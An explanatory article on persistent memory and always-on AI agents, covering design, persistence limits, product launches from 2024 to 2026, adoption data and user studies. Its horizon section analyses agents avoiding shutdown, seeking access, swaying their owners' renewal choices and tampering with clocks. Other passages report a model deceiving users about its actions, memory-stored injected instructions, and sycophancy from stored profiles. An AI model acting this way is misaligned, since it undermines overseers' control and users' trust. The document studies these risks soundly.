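# Commercial and user pressure toward persistent memory and always-on AI agents

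## What memory, continuous operation and persistence limits are

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to text and keeps nothing between requests. It can follow a chat only because the application resends the earlier conversation with each new message. That transcript, including any tool calls such as web searches or file edits, is a session. A new session doesn't include the old transcript, so an assistant without memory starts afresh. Addy Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) repeats a comparison from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

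Users find an agent's forgetting tiresome, but it makes safety simpler. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that the designer of an agent that resets after each task has only the current task to check. If the current prompt is clean and the tool calls stay within bounds, nothing from earlier tasks can do any harm.

Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores about a user or a task and uses in later, separate conversations. Continuous operation means that software starts the model on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person typing a request. A product can have one without the other. A chat assistant may remember a user's diet for years but respond only when the user writes to it, and a script may ask a model for a news summary every morning without giving it any information from earlier runs.

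### How an assistant remembers

Memory of this kind usually leaves the model itself unchanged. The surrounding software stores text and adds the relevant parts to the model's input in a later session.

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved notes. A user asks the assistant to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and the assistant writes a note that later chats can draw on. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's memory system, compares the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also go out of date, since one about an upcoming trip in July is still there, unchanged, in September.

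In retrieval from past chats, by contrast, the old conversations stay where they are, and the assistant searches them when a new question seems to call for it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* treats this search as a separate function from the context Claude remembers and carries forward.

The most ambitious form of memory is background synthesis, in which a process the user never sees reads many conversations, then writes and revises a profile of the person. OpenAI calls this dreaming. In its example, an entry changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The user can read and correct a summary of the profile. But the profile can contain things nobody asked the assistant to remember, and a single line may draw on a dozen conversations, so removing one fact completely is harder than deleting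 a saved note.

### The wake-and-sleep cycle

An always-on agent is an AI system that wakes on timers or events, acts without a fresh prompt and carries state from one stretch of work (a run) to the next, with no set end. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a guide for developers published in November 2026, describes the cycle. An event wakes the agent and starts a session, and the agent works until the task is complete. It then saves information about what happened and sleeps until the next event.

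"Always-on" therefore describes the user's experience. The agent is idle most of the time, and while asleep it uses no tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. Cloudflare, which hosts such agents, describes them in its documentation, *Long-running agents*, as "durable identities, not always-on processes". On its platform, an agent hibernates after about two minutes without activity, while its data and schedule stay in a database. An incoming email, web request, alarm or call from another agent wakes it. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

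Anthropic divides the machinery around the model into five parts:

- The event inbox is a durable list to which every source of events writes and from which a worker program takes the next item. Without it, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event altogether.
- Timers wake the agent at set moments.
- Memory carries information from one run to the next.
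- Permissions determine what the agent may do.
- The outbox is the route by which its work reaches the user.

A small design firm might use an agent to chase unpaid invoices. At nine in the morning, a timer places an event in the inbox. The agent starts, reads its notes, finds a customer three weeks late, sends a reminder, records that it did so and stops. At twenty past two, the customer replies with a promise to pay on the 14th. This email is a new event, so the agent starts again, stores the date, sets a timer for the 15th and stops. The agent might run for only an hour in total over a month, but to the firm's owner it seems to be always on.

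Ding and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover any persistent agent, even one that never acts unprompted. By their definition, a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks counts. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about limits because it separates how long the system remembers from how long it may go on acting.

### Four kinds of limit

A persistence limit is any rule that restricts how long an assistant remembers, runs or keeps its authority. The invoice agent can illustrate the four kinds that matter most.

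**Memory expiry** is the automatic deletion of stored information after a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose the firm keeps every note about a customer for 90 days. In June it loses a March note that the customer's bookkeeper was ill, but it also loses a March note that the customer always pays after the second reminder, which it would rather have kept. Expiry also has to cover anything the software has built from a note, because Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in a derived layer of memory, such as a summary.

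**A cap on run length** stops any single run after a fixed time, number of steps or sum of money. The firm might allow twenty minutes per run. The usual reason is cost. Osmani warns that an agent without budgets and hard caps can spend a week's money for model access in an afternoon. The cap doesn't limit how long the agent stays in use, so an agent that works for twenty minutes every morning could continue for a decade without exceeding it.

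**A time-bounded mandate** is permission to pursue a task until a set date, for instance to chase the first quarter's invoices until 30 June. On 1 July the agent stops, even if two customers still owe money. The limit means little unless the agent's access ends with the task. Ding and colleagues observe that a cached credential can grant access long after the user intended it to lapse. An agent whose task has expired can still get into a mailbox if its password works.

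**Re-authorization** is the user's renewed consent, without which a mandate or access right lapses. For example, a week before the end of June, the owner receives a list of open invoices and is asked whether the agent should continue for another quarter. If the owner does nothing, the agent loses its access to the mailbox. A subscription that renews until cancelled has the opposite default. The default probably matters more than the length of the term, since many owners will not answer.

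### Why anyone would want them

Privacy is the most familiar reason to limit memory. The invoice agent's notes concern people who never chose to deal with it, and over time they will include details such as one person's illness or another's cash problems. Ding and colleagues note that private memory can leak between users or sessions if the software does not enforce boundaries. A company can also limit what its assistant stores instead of how long it stores it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if a user has switched on memory for sensitive topics. But a content rule covers only what its drafters foresaw, whereas expiry also removes details that seemed harmless when the assistant saved them.

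A second problem is that memory can make errors and planted instructions persist. Suppose a debtor's email contains a line telling automated systems that the account is settled and needs no more reminders. An agent without memory would make the mistake once, but an agent with memory may store the line as a fact and skip that customer every morning. Filtering the current prompt would not help then, because the false statement is already in the agent's own notes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently authoritative", meaning that the system reuses a passing remark as if it were established knowledge. They rely on published attacks, which they note do not show how common the problem is in deployed products. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong due date, persist in the same way once saved. Making memories expire does not prevent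 these errors, but it limits how long they cause harm.

Long operation also weakens human oversight. Checking 24 hours of autonomous activity takes a person considerable time, and Osmani describes how the goal can drift meanwhile, as the software repeatedly summarizes the original instruction and loses some of it each time. Early users who spoke to Fortune (2026) found always-on agents fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. When a mandate ends, its owner has a natural opportunity to review what the agent has been doing, but an owner who renews it each quarter without reading the list records consent while providing very little oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci point to organizations that keep human review in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge anything.

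### The horizon argument

The remaining reason is more theoretical and comes from the debate over whether capable AI systems would resist being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes and examines, holds that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a very wide range of final goals. Staying in operation is the standard example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Money, access and computing power are useful for similar reasons. Their benefits come over time, so an agent's reason to acquire them should depend on how much time it has left.

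Suppose the invoice agent could spend ten hours obtaining administrator rights over the firm's accounting system, which would then save an hour a week. With *T* weeks remaining, the net saving is *T* − 10 hours, so the step is worthwhile only if more than 10 weeks remain. With a year left, the agent saves 42 hours overall. With five weeks left, it loses five hours, and an agent whose only goal is to get the invoices paid has no reason to take the step. Similarly, if avoiding a shutdown takes 10 units of effort and each further week of operation is worth 1 unit, the effort is wasted on a five-week job.

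*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) formally defines an agent that acts forever but plans only *N* steps ahead. The agent never invests in a capability that takes more than *N* steps to pay off, so its overseers have fewer long plans to anticipate. Another way to shorten a horizon is to discount the future, multiplying the value of each later period by a factor γ below 1. In the example above, an agent with no end date would value the stream of benefits at γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 10 only when γ is above 10/11 (about 0.91). *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a misaligned agent, meaning one with no built-in aversion to gaining power at human expense. For a fixed probability of shutdown and a finite cost of confronting humans, the agent gains from confrontation only if its discount factor is above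 a critical value.

All of this assumes that the agent's calculation stops where the mandate stops, and there are two ordinary ways in which it may not.

Habitual renewal removes most of the benefit of a short mandate. Suppose the owner renews the five-week mandate each time with probability *q*, and the administrator rights survive renewal. The agent's expected life is then 5/(1 − *q*) weeks. At *q* = 0.5 that is 10 weeks, the break-even point. At *q* = 0.9 it is 50 weeks, and an agent that cares about those later weeks has nearly the incentive it would have with a full year. Worse, the agent now has a reason to influence the owner's decision, because raising the chance of renewal from 0.4 to 0.6 lengthens its expected life from 8.3 weeks to 12.5, which is enough to make the step worthwhile.

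Good engineering practice is to store an agent's goal in memory outside the model. Cloudflare recommends a stored plan that contains the goal, the list of steps and the current position, so that an agent resuming after an interruption can see that it is on step 3 of 7 and carry on. This makes the agent reliable, but it also lets the goal outlast any single run. Twelve runs of 5 periods each, all reading the same plan, give whatever goal it contains a horizon of 60 periods. A cap on run length therefore doesn't shorten the horizon unless limits also apply to the stored goal and the access that goes with it.

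Developers cannot assume that an agent they train will have a short time horizon. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps seems likely to produce agents that care about the longer term by default, and an agent could tamper with whatever clock defines its horizon.

Today's systems may not have incentives of this sort. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to treat human override as a setback. It makes an exception for agents that plan over a shorter period than the goal takes to achieve, and allows that current models may be of that kind. It also records the objection that these models are trained predictors whose goals shift with context. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that an agent might also value human preferences for their own sake, and that this reason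 alone does not establish that self-preservation would win. A well-known mathematical result by Turner and colleagues is that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they go from this result to claims about hoarding resources without extended argument. These are good objections to predictions of catastrophe, but the case for a short mandate requires only that some agents sometimes weigh future benefits. A business agent with a written plan and a standing goal comes close to doing that by design.

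A short horizon also creates risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that must survive on a limited budget and finds that it takes more risk when few rounds remain. In one example, as the horizon lengthens, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. An invoice agent with two days left and a target to meet has little to lose from sending a threatening letter, though the firm will still have to deal with that customer afterwards.

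## How the main AI assistants became persistent, 2024 to 2026

AI assistants gained memory before they could run continuously. In 2024 ChatGPT began to keep notes about its users, but it still responded only when a user prompted it. Over the next two years OpenAI and its rivals added features that start work unprompted, and in September 2026 Meta and OpenAI released always-on personal agents within three weeks of each other.

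Most of the table below covers OpenAI because it released its features to one group of subscribers at a time. ChatGPT has a free version, a cheap tier called Go, Plus at $20 a month, and Pro, which cost $200 a month in 2025 and now starts at $100. Organizations buy separate plans such as Business and Enterprise.

| Date | Company | Feature | Plans and default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | OpenAI | Saved memories, limited test | Some Free and Plus users; on, with an off switch |
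| 5 September 2024 | OpenAI | Saved memories, wide release | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise; on, with an off switch |
| February 2025 | Google | Gemini recalls past chats | Paying subscribers |
| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT draws on all past chats | Plus and Pro; on unless the user had already opted out of memory |
| 3 June 2025 | OpenAI | Lighter version of the same | Free; users can turn it off |
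| September 2025 | OpenAI | Pulse, a daily digest | Pro only; connecting other apps is optional |
| 4 June 2026 | OpenAI | New "dreaming" memory | Plus and Pro in the US first; off by default in healthcare and regulated workspaces |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta | Muse, a personal agent | Free |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Dots, always-on agents | Pro and Business Premium; off by default for Enterprise |
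| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI | Dots for Plus | Plus; on by default for Enterprise |

Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI also gained memory during this period.

### From saved notes to every past chat

ChatGPT's memory feature began as a test with a small share of free and Plus users, announced in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or it could pick up details itself. For example, if a parent mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish, ChatGPT might later respond to a request for a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. Memories were stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat did not delete what ChatGPT had remembered from it. OpenAI also tried to steer ChatGPT away from recording sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to.

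When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's memory feature to free and paying users that September, it added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT saved something. Memory was on by default, but users could open the full list of saved memories from the notice and delete any entry.

In February 2025 Google let Gemini recall past chats for paying users. OpenAI followed on 10 April with a system that drew on all of a Plus or Pro user's past ChatGPT conversations, in addition to the saved notes. Users on those plans got it automatically unless they had already opted out of memory, and they could turn it off in settings.

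Some experienced users disliked the change. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he had been able to browse the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, and that the new feature completely removed that control. He tries a lot of silly things with these models and did not want his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes to affect his work prompts.

Free users received a lighter version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2025. OpenAI said this version provided short-term continuity across conversations, while the paid version developed a longer-term understanding of the user. How long ChatGPT remembered someone therefore depended partly on whether they paid. A company can evidently run an assistant with a shorter memory when it has a commercial reason to.

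### The dreaming system

OpenAI later described the April 2025 change as the first version of dreaming, the background synthesis introduced in the previous section. For more than a year it supplemented the saved notes, because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work on its own. A version that could replace the notes arrived in June 2026, on 4 June according to *ChatGPT's New 'Dreaming' Memory, Explained*.

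ChatGPT writes and revises the user's profile from whatever it can read. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

ChatGPT consults the profile only when relevant context seems likely to improve the reply. It may also use what it finds to word a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. A list of sources can appear below the reply, though it may not show everything that shaped it.

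One of OpenAI's examples shows what users gain from memory. Someone asks what they need to buy to get automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist, and the user must work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it uses stored details of the camera, waterproof housing and both flash models to recommend a specific trigger, and it warns that probably no single trigger would work with both flashes.

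Removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory takes several steps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" in the memory summary only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. To remove the information itself, the user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats and files where it appears, and disconnect any app that holds it. The summary may not list everything. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that the profile is based partly on inference rather than on things the user said. Its reviewer still kept the feature on because it saves people from repeating themselves.

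Some users can switch back to the old list of notes. In workspaces for healthcare and other regulated organizations, the new memory is off unless an administrator makes it available. OpenAI tells those customers not to enter protected health information when using it.

OpenAI tested the system against its two predecessors, the saved notes of 2024 and the combination it used in 2025. It looked at three abilities:

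- To test recall, it asked questions that required a fact about the user and gave credit when the response used the right context.
- To test preferences, it checked, for example, whether a user who had once said they were vegetarian got vegetarian suggestions for meal preparation.
- To test whether memory stayed current, it used questions whose correct answer depended on how much time had passed.

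OpenAI reports improvement on all three, including what it calls a "substantial lift" on the last. In its example, a user back home in California asks what is still open for takeaway food. With the older memory, the assistant suggests a 24-hour McDonald's in Singapore, treating the local time as 5:19 on Sunday morning.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, comparing it with earlier versions. They measure only whether ChatGPT uses a remembered fact correctly. A system could score very well while remembering things the user would have preferred it to forget, which was Willison's complaint.

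OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to provide dreaming to free users about fivefold, and that this made it practical to offer them the feature at all. It planned to extend dreaming to the Free and Go tiers over the following weeks and to increase memory capacity for Plus and Pro.

### Assistants that start work on their own

The simplest way to make an assistant act unprompted is to schedule a task, a saved request that runs at a set time. ChatGPT gained this feature early on, but the user still had to think of the task.

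In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented a version of ChatGPT that used its own computer to carry out a whole job, such as planning a Japanese breakfast and buying the ingredients. It could take many more actions than a chatbot, but it started only when someone asked.

Pulse, which followed in September, ran without a prompt but did very little. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Pulse, a proactive daily feed for users* (2025) reports that it worked overnight, drawing on the user's chats and, with permission, Gmail and Google Calendar, then presented a set of visual cards in the morning. Only Pro subscribers on mobile got the preview. The subscription cost $200 a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes Pulse as both the arrival of a more proactive kind of AI and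 one more feed to scroll.

OpenAI executive Fidji Simo made the company's case for the shift in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She wrote that with chat, people still have to give specific instructions and understand what AI can do. This reasonably explains why many people get little out of chatbots. Without specific instructions, a proactive assistant needs to know a good deal about its user before it can guess what would help, so the new products depended on the memory OpenAI had already built.

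OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention in early 2026, runs on a computer the user controls. The user connects it to a language model and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. A timer starts it at intervals to check whether anything needs attention, and it keeps its memory in text files on that computer. It runs without a premium chatbot subscription, though the user may pay for access to the model. Limits that OpenAI and Google build into their own assistants do not apply to a private copy of OpenClaw.

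The large companies were also moving toward persistent agents. OpenAI introduced workspace agents for teams in April 2026, and Google has its own agent, Gemini Spark. In August, Wired reported a "Persistent mode" for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In July OpenAI had also released ChatGPT Work, which *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as able to keep working on a project for hours. Scheduled tasks had become more flexible by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that a task could run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or watch for changes over time. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent checks a set of dashboards every morning and sends a summary of what has changed.

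### How Dots work

OpenAI announced Dots at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promotes them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". They run on GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model. At the time, OpenAI was dealing with a series of disclosures about agents that had misbehaved in testing. The day before the Dots announcement, it had said it was scrapping a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Platformer's Casey Newton.

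Each Dot has a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) with its own browser. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, this machine is separate from the user's laptop, which the Dot can reach only with explicit permission. The user can open the virtual machine at any time to see what the Dot is doing. A Dot can work with more than 4,000 apps through plugins.

The user gives instructions in ChatGPT by text or voice. OpenAI also built connections to Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that Pro users in the US began getting text messaging on 28 October. The Dot uses the same memory in text messages as in the app, and it can message the user first.

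OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot finding that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user never set this task, so the Dot had to have a record of the purchase, monitor the price and judge that the difference was worth pursuing.

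Newton's own Dot, named Kicker, helped with more tedious work. To fill in a document for an insurance broker, it found the lease, looked things up on city websites and checked budget documents. It also declined an invitation to a radio show that clashed with his schedule.

OpenAI limits what a Dot may do alone. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes built-in rules, which users can add to, for when the agent may act and when it must ask. When a Dot looks for ways to help without an assignment, it can read connected apps but cannot change anything in them, send messages or control a browser. A Dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords, which are hidden from the model. In the US, users approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

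These controls determine which actions need a person's approval, but they don't set an end date. A standing assignment to watch an internet bill continues until the user stops it, so in the previous section's terms it is a subscription that renews until cancelled. Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills* describes a new section of ChatGPT where users can review a Dot's work or stop a job.

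Memory is even less flexible. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that people cannot delete a Dot's memories individually. To remove one memory, they have to delete the whole Dot, along with everything useful it has learned.

### Muse and the other agents

Meta released Muse three weeks before Dots, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented it as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes Muse as aimed mainly at consumers and Dots at workplaces. The article cites a reviewer who found that Muse sometimes made mistakes but worked well enough for average users, especially for comparing products or getting quick answers to complicated questions.

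The more important difference may be how the companies make money. Muse is free, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI charges a subscription for Dots. A subscriber who hardly uses a Dot pays anyway and costs OpenAI less than one who uses it all day. Meta earns from Muse only when somebody buys something, so it has more reason than OpenAI to keep the agent active and allowed to shop. If that permission had an expiry date, Meta could lose income whenever a user didn't renew it.

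Several other companies have entered the market. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* lists Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot, and notes how alike many of the products are. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, accidentally called Dots "Muse" in an interview.

### How quickly competitors followed

Google gave Gemini recall of past chats in February 2025, and OpenAI followed six to ten weeks later, on 10 April. OpenAI announced Dots 21 days after Meta released Muse.

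These short gaps meant that neither Google nor Meta was the only company with its feature for long, but they are weak evidence that one launch caused the next. OpenAI is unlikely to have conceived and built Dots in 21 days. It had given ChatGPT its own computer fourteen months earlier and released Pulse a year earlier, so it already had much of what it needed. It also launched Dots at its annual conference, an obvious occasion for a major product whatever Meta did. The Indian Express reports that people saw Dots as a response to Muse, and Muse's success may well have influenced how OpenAI presented or timed the launch. Friar's slip suggests little more than that OpenAI's executives were thinking about Muse.

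The length of a gap also depends on what counts as a launch. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and opened the feature to most users in September, 205 days later. That span is much longer than either gap between companies. OpenAI's later history of the feature gives April 2024 as the launch date. OpenAI followed Muse with a product for Pro subscribers after 21 days, but took 85 days to offer one for $20 a month. It has given no date for a free version, so by that measure it has not yet matched Muse.

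OpenAI's delays in extending features to its own customers were often longer than the gaps between rivals:

| Feature | First group | Next group | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of past chats | Plus and Pro, 10 April 2025 | Free, lighter version, 3 June 2025 | 54 days |
| Dreaming | Plus and Pro, first version, 10 April 2025 | Free, rollout announced 4 June 2026 | Nearly 14 months |
| Dots | Pro, 29 September 2026 | Plus, 2 December 2026 | 64 days |

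The cost of computing explains at least part of these delays. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why only Pro subscribers could use Dots at first. Altman said that the feature needed a great deal of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used it. OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November, then opened the feature to all of them at no extra charge. Samir Ahmed, who led the work, credited improvements in efficiency. The company had given much the same reason for offering dreaming to free users.

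A company has an interest in citing efficiency rather than fear of a competitor, but both explanations can be true, since a rival's success is a good reason to spend money on making a feature cheaper. If OpenAI's account is even roughly right, the cost of computing has limited persistence without any formal rule, by keeping the longest memory and the most active agents from most users. That limit weakens each time engineers make the models cheaper to run.

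Enterprise customers saw a similar change over the same 64 days. In September an administrator had to turn Dots on, but by 2 December OpenAI had enabled them by default. An organization that doesn't want its staff to use always-on agents now has to opt out.

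## What users want and how well it has been measured

OpenAI's new default for Enterprise customers will raise the number of people with an always-on agent whether or not they asked for one. Most claims that users want persistence have the same problem, because companies build memory and background operation into larger products, switch them on by default, and then count the people who use those products. To work out what users want, we also need to know whether memory measurably helps them, what they tell researchers, and what they do when they can easily turn it off.

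### Adoption

Meta's Muse has the most striking adoption figures. Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, estimated more than 902,000 downloads in the first six days and 3.4 million by 25 September, according to Telecom Talk. Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimated 2.8 million in the US and Canada in the first 12 days. Because the firms made their estimates separately, the 902,000 and 2.8 million figures can't be combined to measure growth between day six and day 12.

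Apptopia also compared Muse with ChatGPT. On what Gulf News calls a comparable basis, Muse had about 1.8 million downloads in its first 12 days and ChatGPT had 1.3 million. The article doesn't explain the adjustment, which removed a million Muse downloads. Even a careful adjustment would probably overstate demand for Muse relative to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had been available on the web for months before its app came out and many of its keenest users had no urgent reason to download it.

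Weekly use is better evidence of what users want than downloads, which show only that people were curious enough to install a free app. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives both figures as of 1 October. *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* (The Information), which draws on internal Meta data, reports that more than 3 million people typed at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used Muse in some way. The difference may include people whose agent was still working on an earlier request, which would be real use of an always-on feature, but it may also include people who opened the app and typed nothing.

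By late October more than 10 million people had signed up for Muse, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that about 25% of users engaged with it daily. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that he also claimed retention among the earliest adopters improved the longer they used it. Meta supplied these figures itself, seven weeks after launch, on a call with investors who had already pushed its shares up sharply.

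Even good retention would not show that people want persistence itself. Muse is a capable agent, free for most people, with access to shops, email and payments, and there is no version without persistent memory to compare it with. Shopping is its most common use, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, and an agent that deleted its notes a month after the parcel arrived would do that job just as well. Ten million people accepting a free agent is also weaker evidence of demand than the same number paying for one. In Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026), Zuckerberg says that Meta isn't charging everyone up front partly because it wants to establish a network of people and businesses.

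### Whether memory makes an assistant more useful

The most widely repeated measurement comes from Anthropic, which sells the feature. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that Anthropic's memory tool, combined with context editing, improved an agent's performance by 39% over a baseline. The memory tool lets Claude read and write files that persist between sessions. Context editing automatically removes old tool results from the model's input when space runs short.

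Context editing alone improved performance by 29%. If the baseline scored 100, context editing raised it to 129 and adding memory raised it to 139, a further gain of about 8%. Roughly three-quarters of the total improvement came from clearing out old material, though the split isn't exact because Anthropic gives no result for memory alone. The test was internal and used complex searches. It measured how well an agent keeps notes during a long job, which is relevant to the invoice agent but has very little bearing on a chatbot that remembers someone's diet.

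Experiments with people have produced smaller effects. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. For a second, it received summaries of earlier sessions, and for a third, it received a profile based on a questionnaire. The second and third groups rated the chatbot as much more tailored to them than the first group did, but they did not find it more useful or competent, or feel closer to it.

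All three ratings rose at about the same rate in every group over the five days. A company whose satisfaction scores rose after it launched memory could easily credit the feature for an increase caused by users' growing familiarity with the product.

Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures grew faster in the memory group, although its members did not report disclosing more. The effect was small, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as exploratory. If it holds up, memory is partly self-reinforcing, because people who disclose more give the assistant more to store. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by Kirk and others in which access to past chats did not change enjoyment or wellbeing but made people more likely to see the AI as a friend.

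With only five days and a new topic each day, little from earlier days could save anyone effort later. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people for four months as they kept a diary with a chatbot called Luke. The software randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from only a summary of past conversations to the summary plus the full record.

On standard tests of recall, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary to 70.1% with the full record. Users rated their satisfaction after each session, and the ratings were nearly the same for both. The full record used 22 times as many input tokens as the summary, and responses took 3.3 seconds on average instead of 1.9.

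Luke often failed to use the information it had. One user mentioned planning to relax with the music Luke had recommended. Luke had the full record in its input, but it replied only with a wish that the music would bring some calm and named none of it. When the researchers asked directly, the same model could list the artists. Memory came up in only about 1.4% of the messages users sent, and in nearly half of those cases Luke raised it. When users referred to the past and Luke picked up the reference, they were noticeably more satisfied, though this result rests on only 48 sessions.

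Sumida and colleagues included the summary in every set-up, so they never compared memory with no memory. Their result suggests that most users wouldn't mind if a company deleted old transcripts but kept a decent summary. It doesn't show how users would react if the summary were deleted too. A small robot study, *M2HRI* (2026), did compare memory with none. Participants rated the robots with memory much higher on recall and awareness of their preferences, and somewhat higher on naturalness. The first two ratings show little more than that the memory was working.

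These trials probably understate the benefit for people with a practical problem, because relationship advice and diaries offer few opportunities like the one in OpenAI's underwater camera example.

### Agreeing with the user too readily

Memory can also make advice worse. Two groups have tested whether a stored profile increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

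Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum had decided that the poster was at fault. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user was at fault.

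With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such a response 30% of the time. In a regression, a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised that rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. For the three models that reacted to the profile, the raw chats had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points. Since the profile contains less information than the chats, Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may matter more than the personal facts.

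*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only agreement that the user's claim didn't deserve, because agreement is often correct. The study tested 14 models on about 3,300 questions designed to elicit agreement with an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The researchers work at Meta, which has no commercial reason to exaggerate a problem with memory.

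The people were invented and the questions were deliberately tempting, so the 7 points can't be taken as the rate of bad advice in everyday use. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can fix most of the problem through training.

Neither study varied the age of the information, so the results give little support to memory expiry in particular. A profile deleted after 90 days could cause as much flattery on day 89 as on day one. The results do support limiting when the assistant consults the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding it when a task calls for factual correction or warranted disagreement.

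Expiry might even make assistants more likely to accept false claims about the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, tests whether an assistant goes along with a user's claim about the past that isn't in its memory. An assistant whose records have expired would find it harder to tell a false claim from a true one that it has forgotten.

### What people ask for

Simon Willison's complaint about control, described in the previous section, began when he asked ChatGPT to put the dog in a photograph into a pelican costume. It also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives, because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. He later had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because ChatGPT already had that information. Willison doesn't object to memory itself, but he asked for a version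 confined to a single project, so that role-play with an imaginary pangolin would stay out of his work. OpenAI released project-only memory three months later.

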